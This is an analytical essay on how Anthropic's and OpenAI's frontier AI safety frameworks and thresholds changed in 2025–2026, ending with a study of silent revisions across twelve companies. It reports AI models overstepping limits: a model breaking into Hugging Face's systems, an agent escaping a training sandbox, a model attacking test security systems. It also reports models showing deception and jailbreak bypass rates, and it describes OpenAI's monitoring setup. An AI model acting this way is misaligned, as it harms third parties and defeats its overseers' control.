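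The company's public position is at least consistent with its stated reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation, which could bind every developer. However, supporting a future law is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in going ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October prospectus for selling shares to the public to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

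### Karnofsky's defense and the critics

Karnofsky gives learning as the main reason for the change, whereas Anthropic's own text emphasizes competition. He writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year, and that it was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws. He denies that a recent discovery about regulation prompted it, and he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. The two accounts are compatible, because he also thinks that a company should not slow down alone.

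He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, with three goals: to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that lawmakers could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first post on the subject even suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals were rushing ahead, as long as any company using it openly admitted that its own development was no longer safe.

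One flaw Karnofsky identifies is that danger proved harder to measure than he and others had expected. They had thought tests would show when a model crossed a dangerous line, early enough to prevent serious harm and clearly enough to persuade governments. Instead, they found a "grey zone". Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone in those conditions would appear to be raising a false alarm.

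Another flaw concerned the levels above ASL-3. Staff generally understood version 2.2 to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached the higher thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared, because people had to choose between measures unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements they hoped would be enough.

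He adds that the risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressure". If declaring a threshold crossed commits a company to something it cannot do, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model has not crossed it, so the strictest commitments may lead to the least honest measurements. The banks in the previous cases likewise reported their risk least accurately when accuracy cost them most. Regulators responded by setting a floor that did not depend on the banks' estimates, whereas Anthropic reduced what its own estimates could trigger.

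Karnofsky aims for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". His reason is that burdensome rules with small benefits lead people to follow their letter and resent their purpose, not that he values profits for their own sake. This principle openly gives practitioners priority, since it is mostly insiders who can judge how much pain a safeguard causes. He also has evidence that softer promises can work. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons, which took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a more recent goal, to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as hundreds of outside bounty hunters. The company reported success in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic had chosen a goal it thought it could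 probably reach, and it judged the result itself.

Mowshowitz accepts little of this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. His reply answers the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of harm, because someone who supported or joined Anthropic expecting it to stop if necessary has lost what they relied on, whether or not the policy's terms allowed the change.

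*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, is more balanced. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. It values the new public documents (a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports) but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

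### The old research threshold and the new one

Version 3.0 also changed what counts as automating AI research. Anthropic had used two thresholds for this since March 2025, and version 3.0 kept a revised form of the higher one.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | ASL-3 security and a written case that misalignment risks are under control |
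| 2.2, higher | AI dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute | Protection from state-backed attackers, as staff understood it |
| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and reports with outside review |
| 3.4 | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation | As in 3.0 |

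Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means two such gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three triplings instead of one, so they have to improve three times as fast.

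Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labor speeds up progress less than proportionally. In her simple model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labor, so tripling that rate would take nine times the labor.

A model that could do everything a junior remote researcher does would cross the old lower threshold. If it doubled the amount of research labor, then by the same arithmetic, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by only about a fifth, far short of the new threshold. Conversely, a model that could not finish a junior researcher's projects alone might still make senior researchers so fast that progress doubled.

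Difficulty of measurement explains the removal of the lower threshold better than convenience does, although the timing was suspicious. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company already had ASL-3 protections and published a report on the model's sabotage risk the same day, so it had done much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Version 3.0 also introduced a threshold for models with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage. Crossing the higher threshold, unlike the lower one, would have had a burdensome consequence, which Anthropic removed.

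Later rewording made the threshold harder to cross in some ways and easier in others. Version 3.4 compares progress with the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, as well as with the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. To use invented figures, if progress averaged ninefold a year but was twelvefold in its fastest stretch, the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold. Anthropic also specified that merely steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. However, the company can declare the threshold crossed based on what it expects, without waiting to observe the doubling. Anthropic called its April rewording minor on its policy page but conceded in the changelog that it involved "some substantive changes".

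### The higher biology threshold and Mythos 5.2

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also became harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. In version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make and use a weapon far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model has had to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could go from design to release without recruiting such a person. But the weapon now needs only to be comparable to COVID-19. A model that greatly helped with one difficult stage might therefore have crossed only the old threshold, while one that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as severe as COVID-19 would cross only the new one.

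In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published that month, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic applied the May wording, so its judgment does not settle whether the model gave the "significant help" that would have been enough in February. Under the company's own plan, a crossing would have required Anthropic to extend existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. None of these steps would have held back a release, so the company had little practical reason to deny a crossing. Declaring one could still have been embarrassing, because Anthropic's risk reports have to discuss whether the company meets the standard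 it recommends to the industry.

### Declaring the research threshold crossed

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about automated research after months of borderline evidence. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of July 15, a week after the latest rewording. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

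METR, which had access to the private report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, so "less than two" was accurate but gave the public a more reassuring impression than the evidence supported. The disagreement was narrow, since most relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private material, did not address the July date. She concluded from METR's public findings, which ran to October, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by early November.

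On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met. Nicholas Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in a prospectus amendment but no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

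These events offer a rough test of Karnofsky's argument about incentives, which implies that a company will more readily declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are lighter. Anthropic made the declaration less than nine months after version 3.0 and based it on forecasts, which is fairly cautious. This also counts against the idea that the company reworded the threshold in July to keep it out of reach. But there are other explanations for the declaration. METR had published its findings five days before, and a company selling shares can face legal claims if it misleads investors about something important.

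Staff had understood the company's old policy to require defenses against state-backed attackers at about this point, or a pause until those defenses were ready. The company gave up that commitment, and under version 3.4 the declaration instead leads to research projects, closer monitoring of the company's own work, and reports. If Karnofsky is right, the old promise might only have delayed the declaration, but if he is wrong, it would have stopped or slowed a leading developer at the point its critics had in mind.

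### Who should judge the safety arguments

In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which of them must argue for the safety of their systems and "which such arguments are adequate". In the nearer term, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Until then, Anthropic's executives make the decision, although the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway.

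Some revisions increased outside oversight. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic would have had little reason to add this if it sought only convenience. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would limit its independence.

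Outside review also leaves the public dependent on what Anthropic agrees to release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, forecasts and staff interviews. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, so readers can compare them with Anthropic's, but they cannot check most of the evidence behind either.

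## OpenAI's thresholds and the first model rated Critical

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause before it had to act on it. OpenAI kept a comparable commitment to halt development of any model that reaches its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate protections. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how this commitment applied to a model called Astra. It had rewritten the threshold sixteen months earlier, which affected both when the commitment applied and what it required.

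### How the framework changed in 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas. They were to score it on the same tests with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower. If that score was critical, OpenAI could continue only work that made the model safer. OpenAI (2025) restated this limit on development in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments. It replaced both limits two months later.

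| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| To release a High model | Safeguards bring its score down to medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| To keep developing a Critical model | Safeguards bring its score down to high | OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk during development |
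| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

In its change log, OpenAI called repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". The criticism is sound, because a model that refuses to answer test questions gets a low score even if a simple trick would make it answer. The score may therefore be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from the model. Since 2025 the company has assessed each safeguard separately. But the new rule replaced a stated ceiling with the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership interpret.

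*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models. This overstates the change, because the old limit also applied to risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough.

In 2023, OpenAI defined a model as Critical if it could help anyone, even someone with no training, create a known biological weapon. Under the 2025 wording, that ability counts only as High, which does not require a halt. The Critical threshold for AI research also became harder to cross. A model once had to do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Now it must be a superhuman researcher, or produce a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024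 and keep that up for several months.

In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI made Critical easier to reach. The 2023 definition required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which testers could hardly have demonstrated for any model. The 2025 definition requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model can instead qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's published case for rating Astra Critical in 2026 rested mostly on its ability to find and exploit flaws, so the company might not have given it that rating under the 2023 wording. Practitioners revising the framework only for their own convenience would have had little reason to make this change.

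OpenAI loosened its testing schedule. In 2023 it planned to test models throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Under the 2025 framework, it mainly tests models it is about to deploy, and adds tests during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, but was happy overall that it updated the framework.

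### Persuasion and the rival clause

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it judged that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would manage persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

A manipulated election might not cause the casualties or economic damage that the definition requires. In 2023 OpenAI had rated persuasion as high if a model could match a "country-wide change agent", reasoning that this could dramatically affect elections. Experience of building models helps with measuring persuasion, but not with deciding whether a distorted election is as serious as a mass poisoning. OpenAI had a better case on measurement. A safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test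 before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons.

Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies might demote a risk just as their models approached it. Her concern would carry more weight if an OpenAI model had been close to the high level for persuasion, but none of the critics Goldman and Kahn quoted claimed that one was.

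The clause about rivals drew similar complaints. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called it part of a race to the bottom. The clause's conditions, such as a public acknowledgement and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's, would prevent the most reckless kind of race if OpenAI applied them strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Rivals can also affect the standard without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

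### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in August that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

This admission weakens the case for giving practitioners priority in setting thresholds, because hardly anyone was better placed than OpenAI's own scientists to know what the model could do. It doesn't establish bias, since an outside body with the same information might have made the same mistake. Monitoring is expensive, so the company had a financial incentive to believe the model did not need it, but no public evidence shows that cost affected the judgment.

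OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest: internal use of its best models and those models' main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It left out some tests and training runs in which models could use tools. The company later tested the safeguards it uses on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but applied it only to its public models.

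### August 7 to August 18

Astra was a different model and was not involved in the July incident. On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence consisted of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

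OpenAI announced its decisions without naming the people who made them. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without consulting the group. OpenAI had already dissolved the team that originally ran the tests and wrote the reports, describing the July move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

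In 2023 OpenAI had worked through a very similar hypothetical case, in which staff forecast that a model will become critical in cybersecurity within six months and the chief executive agrees. Training then stops until safeguards are ready, and an outside audit confirms that they work before development reaches the critical level. In 2026 the company had no such lead time because it discovered the problem by testing a model it had already built.

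The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and the 2025 version listed detailed security practices only for High. OpenAI let work on Astra continue where the new controls were in place and paused the rest. The company could argue that those controls were the required standard, or that being unable to rule out a capability is different from finding it. Both arguments are reasonable, but the framework's wording allowed OpenAI to choose between them.

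On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run and many other workloads were still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

OpenAI also described its new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that running the model with this monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. The percentage increase for a whole training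 run is smaller, because training also uses computing power to update the model.

OpenAI announced on the same day that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the framework mostly dated from 2023, and models were approaching or reaching its thresholds. OpenAI said it wanted the new version to cover training as well as release and planned to involve outside organizations.

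### The restart and the Critical rating

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, saying it had put new safety and security requirements in place, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Ten days earlier, Mia Glaese, one of its safety leaders, had told reporters that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Four days after the restart, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

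The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. Working with experts, it also broke through the defenses of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

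The evidence on safeguards was harder to judge.

- **Refusals.** In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past this layer, though automated filters and account monitoring might have caught some of those.
- **Staying within limits.** OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did.
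- **Restricted access.** OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people working on defense.

A result of zero is encouraging but only puts an upper limit on the true rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 independent tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of never misbehaving. A model may also behave differently in real work than in a simulated test. OpenAI was still running a new round of attempts to break the safeguards when it announced that they were sufficient. It mentioned both internal and external attempts but did not report an independent assessment of whether the safeguards were sufficient.

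OpenAI also published its requirements for a Critical model's safeguards on the same day that it published its conclusion that Astra's safeguards met them. The safeguards had to prevent malicious users from carrying out serious attacks and quickly contain any unauthorized action by the model. OpenAI may have settled on these requirements internally weeks before, but outsiders had no earlier public standard to compare the result with. Koessler and colleagues expect a company to find a risk acceptable in this situation.

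### How much the threshold constrained OpenAI

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI delayed a valuable model because of a capability it had not yet confirmed, when it could have waited for more evidence before acting. Staff spent weeks moving work into more secure environments, which the company says caused great cost and delay. The burden was much greater than that of the precautionary decisions in 2025.

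It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in September it said the two-week pause came after the incident and served to harden its training systems. A company with no thresholds might well have paused after its model broke into another firm. The restrictions on Astra from August 7 are better evidence of the threshold's effect, since Astra was not involved in the break-in and the threshold was the stated reason for them.

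The delay was also short, with only 25 days between the first warning about Astra and the announcement that its safeguards were sufficient. This does not contradict Karnofsky's argument about commitments that a company cannot meet, because OpenAI could put its required protections in place within weeks. The formal Critical rating caused even less delay. OpenAI accepted most of the delay while it could not rule out the capability, and by the time it confirmed the capability, it had already judged the safeguards adequate and restarted its large run.

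A disinterested body might have reached the same conclusions on the same dates, or it might have waited for the remaining tests or asked outsiders to confirm the result. Later events suggest that more time would have been useful. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, an agent escaped in September from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and the company again paused training and testing of its most capable models. The August restart had depended on the security of such environments, so the escape is evidence that OpenAI had been too confident about at least one of them, though the second pause is evidence that it would still accept delays.

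### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unfinished rewrite

The clearest case of OpenAI's practitioners deciding against a release came later that month. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

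The Preparedness Framework sets no pass mark for alignment that would have forced this decision. It calls only for evidence such as "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception, so OpenAI could have interpreted the results leniently but did not. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for the decision, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The loss was also limited, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even so, the decision is hard to reconcile with the view that people inside a company will always find a reason to release. However, OpenAI's relations with its safety staff were sometimes difficult, and in October it fired three safety researchers, who dispute its stated reasons.

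OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day of the Reuters report, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offers early guidelines, and OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) describes the company's protections at each stage, from isolated environments during research to defenses against misuse after release.

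OpenAI assessed Astra under the definition of Critical it had adopted in 2025, so it did not escape the threshold by rewriting it. It did announce a rewrite once the threshold began to constrain it, but its practices became stricter in the meantime. The new text will be better evidence about bias. If OpenAI keeps the duty to halt and adds a published standard for Critical safeguards, the summer's experience will have made the framework stronger. If it removes the duty after learning the consequences of a halt, the change will resemble Anthropic's.

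### Who would set the shared limits

On November 30 OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

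OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text of N words, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity would be easier to compute than the chance of a catastrophe, and an outsider with access to the model could check it on a fresh text. But it measures danger only indirectly. Reinforcement learning could make a model much better at hacking but no better at predicting ordinary text, and a limit on perplexity would then miss the kind of change that made Astra a concern.

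The proposal leaves the most important choices open. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied or what would happen if they did not comply. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post of the same name, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that loosens only when safeguards improve could still stop a company whose safeguards had not improved. But someone has to decide whether safeguards have improved enough, and OpenAI made that decision itself for Astra.

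## How twelve companies' safety frameworks change when revised

Anthropic and OpenAI each loosened some requirements and tightened others, so critics and defenders can both find examples that support their view. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, avoids this problem by counting every change between successive public versions of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks. Five of the companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had never revised their frameworks, so the results describe the other seven.

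Those seven had made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them in full. Most of the rest were revisions for which Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. The twelve therefore leave out version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover, days before that standard first applied.

### Counting changes and silence

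Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". For each one, Zhu checked the framework's next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu put new commitments in a separate group. The twelve comparisons produced 710 entries.

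A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what the company will disclose or what it must do about a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a promise without changing its force is not.

Zhu then read whatever the company had published to explain the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and asked whether someone who read only that would learn of the change. If M is the number of material changes, P the number that the company partly announced and S the number it did not mention at all, then

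strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. It clearly describes four of them in its changelog, including a move from testing every three months to every six. For three others it gives only the topic. For example, it writes that it has "updated our approach to outside review" when it has dropped a promise to let outsiders test its models. It omits the last three. The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

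Both rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If Zhu had split one of the three unmentioned changes in this example into three smaller ones, the strict rate would have risen to 67% and the lenient rate to 42%. Zhu therefore also calculated the rates for whole sections of the real frameworks. This lowered the strict rate from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

### Most changes to existing commitments weakened them

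Companies changed 306 existing commitments, and 230 of those changes (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. The table shows Zhu's results for each revision. xAI published no explanation of any of its revisions, so it has no silent revision rate.

| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened, removed or moved | Commitments added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
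| Anthropic, October 2024 | 57 | 82% | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 60 | 93% | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 32 | 94% | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 23 | 74% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 16 | 38% | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 24 | 46% | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 13 | 69% | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 15 | 73% | 9 | 71% | 25% |
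| xAI, February 2025 | 1 | 100% | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | 27 | 63% | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 | 4 | 25% | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, June 2026 | 34 | 71% | 10 | – | – |

The share of changes that weaken commitments stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. However, the overall figure of 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, only 48% of all changes would be weakenings. That count would be too generous to the companies, since some new commitments are vague, but the additions show that the frameworks did not simply shrink. In one revision, Meta added more commitments than it changed.

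Zhu also counted mixed changes, which made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, as weakenings. Meta, for example, used to say it would not release a model at its "high" risk level. It now allows release, but only with strong additional evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack. Leaving out the 54 mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings to 70%. Even if they all counted as strengthenings, the share would still be about 58%.

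Anthropic's Claude coded all 710 entries, and Zhu individually checked 244 of them and a sample of the rest. Three new runs of the model gave codes that differed from the existing ones on 249 entries, so Zhu reviewed those again. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on the direction of change but included slightly fewer weakenings.

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and had also designed the rules and held the hypothesis. Anthropic's two revisions have some of the highest shares of weakening in the table, even though they were judged by Anthropic's own model, which might have been expected to favor the company. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them seems fairly secure, though the exact percentage is less certain.

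### Which changes the companies disclosed

Across the eight revisions that companies explained, 64% of material changes counted as silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The strict rate is more robust. It fell only from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The other Claude models also agreed less with Zhu about which changes a company had announced, mostly because they distinguished full from partial announcement differently.

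Longer explanations did not reliably reveal more. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision, yet 67% of the changes were still silent under the strict standard. In a separate analysis of Anthropic's April 2026 revision, which the company called minor, Zhu found four weakened commitments and one new one. Anthropic's redline marked all five changes, though not their direction, while the accompanying prose left two of them silent under the strict standard. California began requiring companies to justify material revisions in January 2026, but the share of changes that were silent under the strict standard was 67% after that date, compared with 60% before.

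Companies disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu suggests that people who write changelogs may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual promises that changed, but this would hide both kinds of change equally. Another explanation fits the difference better: organizations may advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal changes.

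This result is weaker than it looks, because the gap almost disappears on the lenient standard, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies were about as likely to mention the topic of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear what had changed when it was a weakening.

Most of the gap also comes from one company. Google DeepMind fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the strict figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those contain only two to four strengthenings.

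### Thresholds and triggers

The 75% covers promises of every kind, including those about governance and security, so it does not measure how often companies loosened their thresholds. Zhu found 69 material changes to thresholds and to the events that trigger testing. Of the 60 that came with an explanation, 60% counted as silent under the strict standard and 18% under the lenient one, the lowest lenient rate of the nine categories. Companies usually acknowledged that something about their thresholds had changed, but often did not specify what. Governance changes were silent most often, at 78% under the strict standard.

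Zhu also noticed that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds and triggers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had promised an extra round of tests whenever a model's performance increased sixfold, but replaced this with separate criteria for how people would use the system. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had covered models that could be used, or had been used, to speed up progress substantially ("e.g. 2x") from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, and the revised threshold omitted the figure and the dates and covered only models that had been used this way.

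The old figure was only an example, so Google DeepMind already had some room for interpretation. But a number lets outsiders argue with the company. METR could compare Anthropic's own figures with its threshold of two, but nobody could make that comparison with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Without "can", a model crosses the threshold only after it has accelerated research, so the threshold gives no advance warning.

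### SaferAI's scores

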